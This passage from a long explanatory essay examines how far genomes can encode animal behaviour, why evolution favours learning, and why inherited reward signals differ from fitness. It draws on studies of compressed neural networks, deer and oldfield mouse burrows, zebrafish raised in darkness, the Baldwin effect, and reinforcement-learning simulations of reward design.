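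### How far the experiments resemble evolution

In the training cycle, what the large network learns in one round directly changes the genome that the next round inherits. Biologists call this *Lamarckian* inheritance, after the naturalist who thought that parents could pass on characteristics acquired during life. In real animals, what the brain learns does not change the inherited genome in this way, but Shuvaev and colleagues respond that natural selection can have a similar effect over many generations. If learning a skill early helps animals survive, selection will favour genes that make it easier to learn, until the skill needs hardly any learning. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

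The researchers also use gradient descent to adjust both networks, whereas evolution relies on variation and differences in reproduction. Their experiments therefore show that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but not that selection would find them. The tasks are narrow, and the researchers chose the large network's architecture in advance.

Experiments with other search methods reduce the first of these worries. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an evolutionary search by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that adjusted only the probabilities that different types of neuron connect. The resulting networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, could compute and control movement before any learning. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact set of developmental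 instructions had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired networks, and that rules for changing connections during use let them adapt further. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks, their weights followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks, and the paper did not test other compact encodings.

### Wiring rules as the genome

The genomic network is a general-purpose device, and real neurons do not consult one before connecting. Barabási and Beynon used a model closer to biology, in which the genome specifies which genes each neuron uses and how the products of those genes attract one another. They write this as

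*W* = *XOX*ᵀ.

The table *X* lists how strongly each neuron uses each gene, *O* lists how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and *W* contains the resulting weights. The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of *X*. If one neuron uses only gene 1, another uses only gene 2, and *O* gives the pair a value of 0.8, the weight between the neurons is 0.8. If neurons use several genes, the model adds up the contributions of all the pairs.

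Training adjusts *X* and *O* and never changes the weights directly. Barabási and Beynon first tried this on a simple MNIST network with 7,840 weights, which ordinary training brings to 93 percent accuracy. With five genes, the model exceeded 80 percent accuracy using half as many parameters. With nine genes, it matched ordinary training but needed 90 percent as many parameters, because *X* has a separate entry for each pairing of a neuron and a gene.

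The large savings came from placing the neurons on a grid and letting each neuron's position determine which genes it uses, as in the example of the four corners. Each gene then needs only three numbers, two for the centre of the region where it is active and one for how far that region spreads, so the length of the description no longer depends on the number of neurons. In a larger network with about 620,000 weights, the model passed 80 percent accuracy with roughly 155 numbers. This is a 4,000-fold compression, about four times the compression at which the genomic network scored 79 percent.

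Part of this success is due to the task. Barabási and Beynon compared their model with one that builds weights from random patterns and learns only how to combine them, a standard way to measure how few learned numbers a task requires. The two did about equally well for the larger network, so recognizing digits evidently needs few learned numbers, whether or not the encoding resembles biology.

The model did better on transfer between digits and clothing than Shuvaev and colleagues' network had. Barabási and Beynon trained a network on one of the two tasks, froze its first layer, and trained only the second layer on the other task. Going from clothing to digits, ordinary networks reached less than 70 percent, while networks built by wiring rules reached 80 to 90 percent. Going from digits to clothing, ordinary networks reached less than 65 percent and rule-built networks 75 to 80 percent.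 Even rule-built networks whose first layer had never been trained beat the ordinary ones, so some of the advantage came from the spatial arrangement itself. The test the model failed had instead let the whole network change and measured how fast it learned.

On harder problems the savings were smaller. In the expanded journal version, *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), Barabási, Beynon and colleagues applied the rules to a classic image-recognition network. The rule-built version scored 96.7 percent on MNIST with 29,457 numbers, while the standard version scored 98.95 percent with 61,706. On CIFAR-10 the rule-built network did slightly better than a standard one of equal length, at 52.5 against 50.6 percent, but both scores are poor for that task.

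### Burrows without a teacher

Artificial networks can show that compact rules can encode a skill, but finding out whether evolution has used such rules requires studying animals. Zador's most striking example is the burrows of North American *Peromyscus* mice. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops short of the surface. Its close relative, the deer mouse, digs a single short tunnel to a nest.

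In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (2017), Metz, Bedford and colleagues had deer mice and oldfield mice raise each other's pups. The young mice still dug the burrows of their own species. Deer mice raised by oldfield parents dug complete burrows about as often as those raised by their own parents (4 of 14 against 5 of 20), and none built an escape tunnel. Among young oldfield mice, 8 of 16 raised by deer mice built escape tunnels, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a slight effect of upbringing, but the results suggest that upbringing explains little of the difference between the species.

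The age at which the mice start digging is also evidence against learning. Oldfield mice dug complete burrows as early as 17 days after birth, a week before the usual age of weaning, and their burrows were miniature versions of adult ones. Deer mice started ten days later. Faster general development doesn't explain the difference, since the oldfield mice were smaller than the deer mice and ran less on a wheel. The review *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* reports that mice from lines kept in the laboratory for several generations still dig the burrows their species digs in the wild.

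According to the same review, the genetic difference between the species probably involves only a handful of places in the genome, with separate ones affecting the length of the entrance tunnel and the presence of an escape tunnel. Metz and colleagues bred hybrids and found that one stretch of oldfield DNA made young mice more likely to dig early (65 percent against 39 percent) and made adult burrows about six centimetres longer. It explained only about a tenth or less of the variation in each trait.

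These findings count the genetic changes that separate two kinds of burrow, not the information needed to dig one. Another review, *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, notes that all *Peromyscus* species dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, so the oldfield mouse inherited most of what it needs to dig from ancestors it shares with the others. Metz and colleagues suggest that the DNA they identified may affect the drive to burrow. If so, a mouse could dig a longer tunnel by inheriting a stronger urge to dig, which takes much less information to specify than a plan of the tunnel. The local soil can determine some of the remaining details. *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice* reports that in wild oldfield mice, burrow length is consistent across populations while depth varies with the soil.

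Other behaviour in the same genus does depend on upbringing. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes experiments that swapped pups between cotton mice and white-footed mice. As adults, the cotton mice would mate with the species that had raised them, but female white-footed mice still preferred their own. Closely related animals with genomes of similar size can therefore differ in whether they inherit a preference or learn it.

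### Circuits that form in silence

The mice had working brains while they grew up, so experience of some kind might still have shaped their circuits. An experiment on zebrafish removed nearly all such experience. Young zebrafish turn and swim with a moving background, which keeps them in place in a stream. To do this, a fish has to see which way the background is moving, combine that evidence over several seconds and steer to match.

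In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised fish in complete darkness. When the fish first saw moving stripes, six days after fertilization, 94.9 percent of their turns were in the correct direction, compared with 96.7 percent for fish raised normally.

Darkness removes visual experience, but neurons also fire spontaneously before an animal can see, and this activity might tune the circuits. The researchers therefore raised other fish in an anesthetic that blocks the electrical pulses neurons signal with. They applied it from 36 hours after fertilization until the test on day six, which covers all the critical phases of circuit formation. The fish could swim immediately after the drug was washed out, and 55 percent of their turns were correct. They recovered in the dark, and their accuracy rose to 75 percent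 after two hours, 89 percent after six hours and 93 percent after a day, close to the 96 percent of normal fish.

The fish may have recovered slowly because the drug took hours to clear, or because they were rapidly tuning unfinished circuits. To find out which, the researchers recorded activity across the brain as the fish woke up. If the circuits were still being tuned, neurons would respond to any motion at first and only later respond most strongly to one direction. Instead, this preference appeared as soon as the neurons became responsive. Fish that had spent only one hour under the drug showed the same pattern, though they recovered faster.

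The treatment left many fish with hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, and even after a day they swam at half the normal rate or less. The drug blocked only electrical pulses, so neurons could still spontaneously release small amounts of chemical messengers, which Barabási and colleagues think is probably essential for building circuits. Their result shows that this circuit can form without electrical pulses, but other communication between cells may still be necessary.

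Studies of other zebrafish circuits largely support this conclusion. *Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* describes an experiment on fish that lacked the cells connecting the eye to the brain. When researchers artificially stimulated a region that normally detects prey, four of seven such fish made the tail movement used in hunting, compared with five of seven normal fish. Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* that the basic pattern of connections in the fish's main visual centre forms without input from the eyes, but that visual experience affects its fine structure.

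Mice provide stronger evidence of genomic compression than zebrafish do. A young zebrafish has only about 100,000 neurons, so its genome might have room to list all their connections, even at a thousand per neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and at the same density the list would be hundreds of times longer than its genome could hold. The genome must therefore use compressed instructions to specify the wiring that lets a mouse dig its species' burrow.

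### Which behaviours fit

Premise 2 is false if "detailed behaviour" includes digging a burrow with an escape tunnel. A narrower version still holds, because a genome cannot encode behaviour that depends on arbitrary wiring throughout a large brain, but it can encode behaviour whose circuits follow from rules that are short enough to inherit and that a growing brain can carry out. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to encode burrow digging or web building, so the boundary between what a genome can and cannot encode is unknown, and experiments with digits and video games cannot locate it for animals.

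Whether a genome could specify a goal depends on more than the length of the goal's description. The grandmother's recipe for the rice pudding that the girl loves would take only a few thousand bits in English, far less than a genome holds. But the recipe can be that short only because its reader has already learned what rice, milk and a pan are. A genome would also have to specify the circuits that recognize them.

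The genome had room for many other behaviours, as the mice and fish show, so its size alone cannot explain why people learn so much of what other animals inherit.

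## When evolution favours learning over fixed behaviour

Premise 3 is that evolution supplied learning machinery because the genome had no room for finished behaviour. Animals may also have to learn things that would easily fit in the genome. Suppose fruit grows in one of two groves, east or west, and the grove changes unpredictably from one generation to the next. Recording the right grove takes only one bit, and a genome has room for billions. But a gene for heading east that helped the parents find fruit gives their offspring no information about which grove has fruit now.

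Information can therefore be missing from a genome because it would not fit, or because it did not exist while selection was shaping the genome. A genome of unlimited length would remove only the first cause. It could list every connection in a human brain and record anything that stays true across generations. It could even hold a separate plan for every possible arrangement of fruit trees, but the animal would still have to look around to find out which plan applied. Animals with such genomes might get by with simpler learning machinery, but they would still need experience. The girl who loves rice pudding, for instance, could only have learned from experience which dish her grandmother would cook.

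### Instructions written in advance

The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), compares genes to the programmer of a chess computer. The programmer cannot choose the computer's moves during the game, so has to prepare it beforehand. A list of the best move in every possible game would be far too long, and the programmer does not know what the opponent will do, so the programmer gives the computer general rules for choosing moves.

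Dawkins argues that genes act too slowly to control behaviour directly. They work by controlling which proteins cells make, and building an animal this way takes weeks or months, while the animal has to react to a predator within a fraction of a second. Genes can therefore affect behaviour only by building a nervous system beforehand. A polar bear's thick coat is also built in advance, and is in effect a prediction that its surroundings will be cold. Such predictions fail when conditions change faster than selection can follow.

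One solution Dawkins describes is a capacity to learn. The inherited program supplies reward signals by marking some experiences, such as a sweet taste, as pleasant and others, such as pain, as unpleasant. He says this design needs far fewer detailed rules and can cope with changes that no one could have predicted in detail. A larger genome would remove only the first advantage.

### When experience is worth having

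Having to learn puts young animals at a disadvantage, which Zador illustrates with two imaginary species. Members of one perform at 98 percent of their adult ability from birth, while members of the other start at 50 percent and need a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. The learning species can win only if learning takes it to a higher adult level, as it may when conditions change within a lifetime. Zador's example is a fruit-eating animal that inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

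Change favours learning only when what an animal learns stays true long enough to be useful. A 1991 model by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguishes change between generations from change within a lifetime. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarizes his conclusion that learning has an advantage when events change between generations but follow a regular pattern within a generation.

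Suppose an animal lives for ten days, visits one of the two groves each day and gets a meal if it picks the one with fruit. An animal with fixed behaviour always goes east. A learner picks at random on the first day, and afterwards goes wherever the fruit was the day before. The table gives the average number of meals in a lifetime.

| Where the fruit grows | Always goes east | Learner |
|---|---|---|
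| East, in every generation | 10 | 9.5 |
| East or west with equal chance, then the same grove for life | 5 | 9.5 |
| East or west with equal chance, changing at random every day | 5 | 5 |
| East on 80 percent of days, at random | 8 | 6.6 |

The learner does better only in the second row, where the good grove varies between generations but stays the same within each. In the first row, it loses half a meal finding out what the other animal inherited. In the third, the location of yesterday's fruit doesn't predict today's, so even a slight drawback to learning would favour fixed behaviour. In the last row, the learner does worse than an animal that ignores its experience, because whenever fruit happens to appear in the west, the learner goes there the next day and usually finds nothing.

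These averages overstate how well the fixed animal in the second row does. It gets ten meals in half of the generations and none in the others, and a family line that starves in one generation has no descendants to benefit from the next good one.

A better design would combine the two by going east on the first day and learning after that. Suppose the fruit is in the east in a fraction *f* of generations and stays in the same grove for life. The fixed animal then averages 10*f* meals and the combined one 9 + *f*, so the ability to learn is worth

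(9 + *f*) − 10*f* = 9(1 − *f*)

meals. At *f* = 0.9 this is 0.9 of a meal, and learning pays if it costs less than that. At *f* = 1 it is worth nothing. The value also shrinks as life gets shorter, since an animal that lives for only two days gains just 1 − *f*. This fits Zador's observation that insects and other short-lived animals inherit most of what they do.

Learning has drawbacks for living animals. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney lists the time and energy it takes and the mistakes that learners make. In fruit flies, forming long-term memories is associated with a shorter life and fewer eggs.

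### Flies bred under controlled change

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change largely determine when learning evolves. But such models are difficult to test on wild animals, because comparing living species means assuming a great deal about the conditions their ancestors faced, much of which nobody can know.

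Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, avoided this problem by controlling the conditions in which fruit flies evolved. They varied the *reliability of experience*, which is how well a fly's past encounters predict the best choice, and the *fixity of the best action*, which is how consistently the same choice is best across generations. In the example of the groves, *f* measures fixity, and reliability is the chance that today's fruit is where yesterday's was.

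The experiment ran for 30 generations and formed part of Dunlap's doctoral work. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that the interaction between the reliability of experience and the fixity of the best choice determined whether learning evolved, as theory predicted. Reliable experience is of little use to a fly if the best choice never changes, because an unlearned preference works just as well. Learning from unreliable experience does not help even when the best choice changes.

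This result is evidence that learning can evolve because selection cannot supply the information a fixed behaviour needs, even when that information would fit in the genome. A preference for one of two options takes very little information to specify, and thirty generations of selection did not give some flies much larger genomes than others. Genome size therefore cannot explain why some populations came to rely on learning and others did not. However, the experiment tested a simple choice in an animal with a small brain, so it does not show how often the same cause explains learning in mammals.

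Selection can also affect which kinds of experience an animal learns from most easily. In a second experiment, Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever type of cue had been reliable for their population. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of animals that are active soon after birth, relates this to a classic finding about rats. They easily learn to associate a taste with later sickness, or a sight and sound with an electric shock, but have more difficulty with the opposite pairings. The bias reflects only that taste was a good clue to what had made the rat's ancestors sick, so each rat still has to learn which foods are poisonous.

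Selection for better learning does not always work, at least over the span of a laboratory experiment. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selection changed flies' climbing but not their learning or memory. It notes that an earlier experiment increased learning speed and long-term memory by making flies' choice of where to lay eggs depend on a bitter taste. Selection may fail because the population lacks the right inherited variation, or because the test rewards something other than learning.

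### How learning can guide selection

The models so far suggest that learning should disappear when the best behaviour never changes. A computer simulation shows why some learning can persist even then, and how learning can help selection find a fixed behaviour.

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) imagined organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. Only one combination of present and absent connections is useful, so a brain with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none. Each connection has a gene that comes in three forms. One sets the connection correctly, one sets it incorrectly, and one leaves it as a switch that the organism can flip as it learns.

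Turney gives the details of the simulation. A thousand organisms start with a random mix of genes, of which a quarter are correct, a quarter wrong and half learnable. Each organism then has up to 1,000 random guesses at its learnable settings, and stops if it finds the useful combination. Its fitness is

*F* = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*)/1,000,

where *i* is the number of guesses it used. An organism born with all 20 correct settings scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. A single wrong gene guarantees failure, because the organism cannot change it by learning. Only about three of the first thousand organisms can be expected to have no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ is about 0.3 percent).

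Without learning, an organism with every setting correct would appear about once in a million random tries, and 50 generations of a thousand organisms amount to only 50,000 tries. Learning makes partly correct genomes useful. The formula gives these averages for organisms with no wrong genes.

| Settings left to learning | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
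| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

An organism with ten correct genes and ten learnable ones usually finds the correct combination within its lifetime, and one with more correct genes finds it sooner and leaves more offspring. Selection therefore favours each additional correct gene, although the brain provides no advantage until all 20 settings are correct. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial, otherwise useless subset of the required genes. What an organism learns does not enter its genes, so its offspring have to start guessing again.

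This guidance is one half of the Baldwin effect. The other half, in which genes gradually take over a skill because learning it lowers fitness, remains incomplete in the simulation. Wrong genes soon vanished, but about 45 percent of the genes were still learnable after 50 generations. This is because replacing the final learnable gene with a correct one raises fitness only from 19.96 to 20, or about 0.2 percent, as the last two rows of the table show. An organism needs just two guesses on average to set one switch. Turney describes a longer run by Inman Harvey in which the share of learnable genes kept falling over 500 generations but never reached zero, because random changes kept reintroducing them.

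The persistence of these genes makes learning weaker evidence that a genome lacks space. Every organism had a gene for each connection, so its genome had room for the complete answer, which was the same in every generation. Some settings stayed learnable simply because organisms learned them so easily that fixing them genetically brought little advantage. The same may be true of many stable facts about the world. Unsupported objects fall in every generation, and a child sees this constantly, so genes that supplied this knowledge in advance might bring very little benefit.

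Hinton and Nowlan claimed that selection without learning never solved the problem, because mating would usually break up a perfect organism's combination of genes and leave, on average, less than one perfect descendant. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found an error in this argument. In the simulation, a child takes one parent's genes up to a random point and the other's after it. If the partner's genes are random, the child has about a 1 in 19 chance of being perfect. A perfect organism has a fitness of 20, which gives it 20 matings, so it can expect about 20/19 perfect children, slightly more than one.

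Santos and colleagues then ran the simulation without learning. In 14 of 100 runs, the perfect combination took over the population within 150 generations. They calculate that it would take over in about 15 generations in an infinite asexual population, but such a population already contains the perfect combination at the start. Their results show that learning is not necessary to solve the problem, but it still helps. With a thousand sexual organisms, most runs without learning failed, whereas learners got most of the way to the perfect combination in fewer than 50 generations.

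It is uncertain how far this applies to real evolution. Hinton and Nowlan say the effect matters only where selection would otherwise struggle to find a path to an adaptation, and that biologists who think most adaptations can improve in small useful steps have little reason to care about it. Santos and colleagues write that there appears to be no clear empirical evidence for Baldwin effects. The simulation shows that ordinary selection can make learned abilities partly innate, but not whether this happened to many of them.

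The simulation also assumes that organisms recognize when they have found the useful combination. Otherwise they would go on guessing and lose it. Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can operate. They add that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors pursued by learning. In the simulation, the organism's signal of success matches fitness perfectly, whereas real animals rely on inherited reward signals that match it less well.

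### How much of the brain learns from scratch

All of these models assume that an animal can learn, but none specifies which parts of its brain do so. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes that the brain has a learning part and a steering part. In his account, the learning part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions, and he estimates that it makes up about 96 percent of the brain's volume. These regions *learn from scratch*, meaning that their output is useless at first and becomes useful only as learning changes their connections. The steering part is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it develops largely to an inherited design. It controls reflexes and basic drives, and supplies many of the signals that train the learning part.

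Byrnes argues that the cortex learns from scratch, but he accepts that the genome largely determines which of its regions connect to which, how they learn and what input they receive. He compares the cortex to an image-recognition network before training, which has random weights but a fixed arrangement of layers that makes some patterns easier to learn. He guesses that describing the inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions.

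The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope make a similar assumption in shard theory, their account of how values form. They propose that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random, and that inherited reward circuits then strengthen learned tendencies to act in particular situations. On this view, a person's values are collections of such tendencies. If the cortex instead starts with detailed circuits for recognizing a parent or a rival, genes could shape values more directly.

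The genome's small size does not show which parts of the brain learn from scratch and which are built in. If the brain's connections were spread evenly by volume, a list of those in the steering part alone would still need about 25,000 times the genome's capacity. Development would have to build that part from compact rules too, and the bit count does not explain why such rules could shape the brainstem but not the cortex, so the case for learning from scratch needs evidence from brains.

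The best-known evidence comes from ferrets, which are born before the nerve fibres from their eyes have finished connecting. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues removed some of these fibres' usual targets in newborn ferrets and cut the pathway that normally carries sound to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eye then grew into the part of the thalamus that handles sound, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. Many neurons there came to respond best to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

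The ferrets could also use these signals. In work published in 2000, the researchers rewired only one side of each animal's brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and to another after a sound. When a light then appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

This is strong evidence against a detailed inherited plan that makes the auditory cortex suitable only for hearing. Zador's observation that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, with some differences, is further evidence against such a plan. A short genome could save space by reusing one design for different inputs. But the ferret results do not show that this shared design is useless before learning. The rewired neurons were arranged in a less orderly way than those in a normal visual cortex, which suggests that the two regions also differ in inherited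 ways. Some of the organization could also have come from growth rules that respond to any patterned input, without much learning about the visual world.

Zador cites evidence that points towards more inherited knowledge. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces on first sight, and human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth. Neither fact refutes Byrnes, because a crude face detector in the steering part could direct a newborn's gaze while the cortex learned the details. The zebrafish in the previous section, which steered correctly after growing up without visual experience, also fit his division, since much of the circuit they use lies in the midbrain and hindbrain.

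Genetic studies raise a different objection. Genetic differences between people are associated with differences in structure throughout the cortex. The heritability of many behavioural traits, meaning the share of their variation associated with genetic differences, also increases from childhood to adulthood. If the cortex learned from scratch, one might expect experience to matter more with age. Byrnes answers that people with similar inherited reward signals tend to end up with similar activities and companions, and that this takes time. Someone who inherits a strong response to sweetness may become a keen baker at thirty without having a gene for baking. Heritability therefore shows that genes influence an outcome, but not whether they act through reward signals, the general layout of the cortex or detailed wiring.

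Locating the circuits behind an inherited skill would be more informative. Oldfield mice would be good subjects because they dig escape tunnels without a model to copy, and researchers have not traced this innate skill to particular circuits. If the circuits were in the cortex and worked before a mouse had ever dug, the claim that the cortex learns from scratch would be false for at least one complex behaviour. If they were in the brainstem and hypothalamus, a mouse could inherit the ability to dig its species' burrow and still have to learn nearly everything its cortex does.

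## Why inherited reward signals differ from fitness

Under Premise 4, goals form during life, so learning needs a signal to follow from the start. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal must inherit at least part of this signal. An animal that learns has to evaluate the results of its actions to tell which ones to repeat. If it learned how to evaluate them, an earlier evaluation must have guided that learning, and the chain has to end in one that was never learned. Pleasure and pain are not features of the physical world, so the tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that help an animal reproduce had to evolve.

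Selection favours whichever evaluators lead to more surviving offspring, but animals do not inherit a reward for fitness itself because fitness is a very poor signal to learn from.

### Learning from births

Suppose a girl received a reward only when she had a child. If she had her first at thirty, the reward would follow thirty years of meals, journeys and friendships, with nothing to show which of them had helped. And because learning ends with death, she could learn nothing from a fatal mistake.

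Births are also too few to learn from. Suppose women on one diet have four surviving children on average, and women on another have 4.4. If births are independent chance events, the number of children varies by about two (the square root of four) from one woman to the next. A comparison of the average over *n* lifetimes on each diet would then show a typical chance difference of

√((4 + 4.4)/*n*)

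children. Reducing this to 0.2, half the real difference, takes 210 lifetimes on each diet. Selection can detect the advantage because it acts on many women over many generations, but one woman has only one lifetime.

An animal cannot sense its fitness directly. Fitness includes the reproduction of relatives, some of which happens out of the animal's sight or after its death, and no sense organ detects copies of its genes. Symons stresses that fitness is also an average over many bearers of a design, so even a complete count of one animal's descendants would be a noisy sample. A programmer can compute a simulated agent's evolutionary fitness and use it as a reward, but an animal's body can build a reward only from what it detects.

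*Learning and evolution* contrasts the single number that selection acts on, the number of offspring, with the plentiful information that an individual receives through its senses throughout life. That information shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing, but evolution may be able to turn it into reinforcement signals that the individual generates for itself. Sweetness is one such signal. A girl tastes it within a second of the first spoonful, so she can use it to compare hundreds of dishes.

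Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain the same arrangement as a way to combine two sources of information. Evolutionary history has established that food is advantageous, which no individual could learn alone in time, and the individual knows where food is today. An inherited desire for food lets the individual use its local knowledge to pursue something that helped its ancestors survive.

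### A reward for drinking

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a simulation to test whether fitness would be the best reward for an animal that could sense it immediately. They define the best reward as the one that gives agents the highest average fitness after each has spent a lifetime learning from it in a randomly drawn environment. The agents learn from the reward, and fitness is used only to evaluate the result.

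The first simulated animal lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner holds food and another holds water. These locations stay the same throughout an animal's life but differ from one animal to the next. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. A thirsty animal cannot eat. An animal's fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing directly.

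The animal learns by a standard method called Q-learning. For every situation and action, it stores an estimate of the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate for the new situation),

where *α* sets how fast it learns. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

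Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations. For each function, they simulated many lifetimes and used the learning settings that worked best for it. The table shows the reward function that performed best.

| Condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward per step |
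|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

When the animal is hungry, which is nearly all the time, its reward is 0.04 lower if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty like this. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value did better than no penalty. Some of the other reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that animals drank too often and ate too little.

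The penalty probably helps because the animal's reward improves on the step after it drinks. Otherwise, drinking brings no reward until the animal has crossed the grid and eaten, and Q-learning needs many trips to propagate that reward back to the decision to drink. With unlimited experience, Q-learning would eventually find the best behaviour from the fitness-based reward too, but the animal has only one lifetime to learn.

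Penalizing every hungry step also makes the animal explore more. Its estimates of each action's value start near zero, so a negative reward makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest reward, a positive value for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly because it lacked this effect.

Their second experiment produced a reward that encouraged something like play. Two boxes in corners of the grid held food when closed. The food escaped one step after the animal opened the box, so the animal had to eat at once. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did then could raise its fitness. The researchers searched more than 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized a hungry animal 0.05 per step but only 0.01 when a box was half open, which encouraged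 it to open boxes. Animals with this reward opened empty boxes for half their lives and collected food at nearly full speed as soon as it appeared. Animals rewarded only for fitness had to start learning when the food appeared.

Living animals also seek experiences that bring no immediate benefit. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe hungry rats that explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. The evidence favours an inherited reward over psychologists' earlier view that animals learned to value such experiences because they had led to food or safety. A learned reward loses its power unless it is often paired with what it predicts, whereas exploring stays rewarding without such pairing, and children explore very soon after birth. The researchers conclude that the rewards for eating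 and for exploring differ only in how directly they relate to reproduction.

The researchers chose in advance which conditions the reward could depend on, and their exhaustive search could find the best reward even if natural selection could not reach it. Other researchers later used an evolutionary procedure to find reward functions for the same hungry and thirsty animals, with promising early results. Still, the simulation is enough to answer the original question, because a reward different from fitness produced more fitness even though fitness registered immediately.

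### Limited learners

A learner without limits might not need the extra rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) develop this idea for artificial agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, with the designer's goal taking the place of fitness. They conclude that an agent with limited abilities often serves its designer better when its own goal differs from the designer's, and that the best goal to give it depends on its limits.

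In their first experiment, Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that hunts worms on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of moves ahead, but it sometimes needs to plan eight moves ahead to foresee the meal. A bird that plans fewer moves often foresees no reward in any direction and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place, and searched for the best weighting of the two rewards. Some birds with the improved reward did at least as well as birds that planned two moves further ahead but were rewarded only for eating.

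The improvement vanished at both extremes of planning depth. A bird that looked zero moves ahead acted at random regardless of its reward, and one that looked eight moves ahead behaved perfectly when rewarded only for eating. The researchers conjecture that this holds generally and that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from its designer's aim.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had searched.

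| Bird | Worms per step | About one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 170 steps |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Keeps track of where the worm may be | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

A bird whose reward exactly matched the designer's aim did far worse than one moving at random. The best reward gave almost seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating (0.989 against 0.147), although the designer cared only about worms. This weighting made up for much of the bird's missing memory.

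The best reward depended on the bird's limits. One grid contained a dark room where the bird could not tell two positions apart, so its predictions there were wrong. The best reward in this grid penalized places that the bird predicted badly, and the bird learned to take a longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for a bird rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best possible bird that avoided the room. The same reward worked in a grid where a fan blew the bird off course. There the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 when rewarded only for eating. An aversion to unpredictable places is useful in many environments, so it is the kind of preference a genome can carry.

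These rewards differ from the designer's aim because the simulated agents have limited foresight, memory and time to learn, not because the aim takes too long to write down. A reward only for eating is the simplest in the set, and the better rewards add terms to it. In the hungry and thirsty grid, a reward based on fitness needs two values and the best reward uses four. A larger genome would not have favoured the fitness-based reward in either case. How much these limits explain about people is a separate question.

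### Evolving the evaluator

In those experiments, researchers picked the best reward from a list. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman instead asked whether learning could get started with natural selection as the only feedback.

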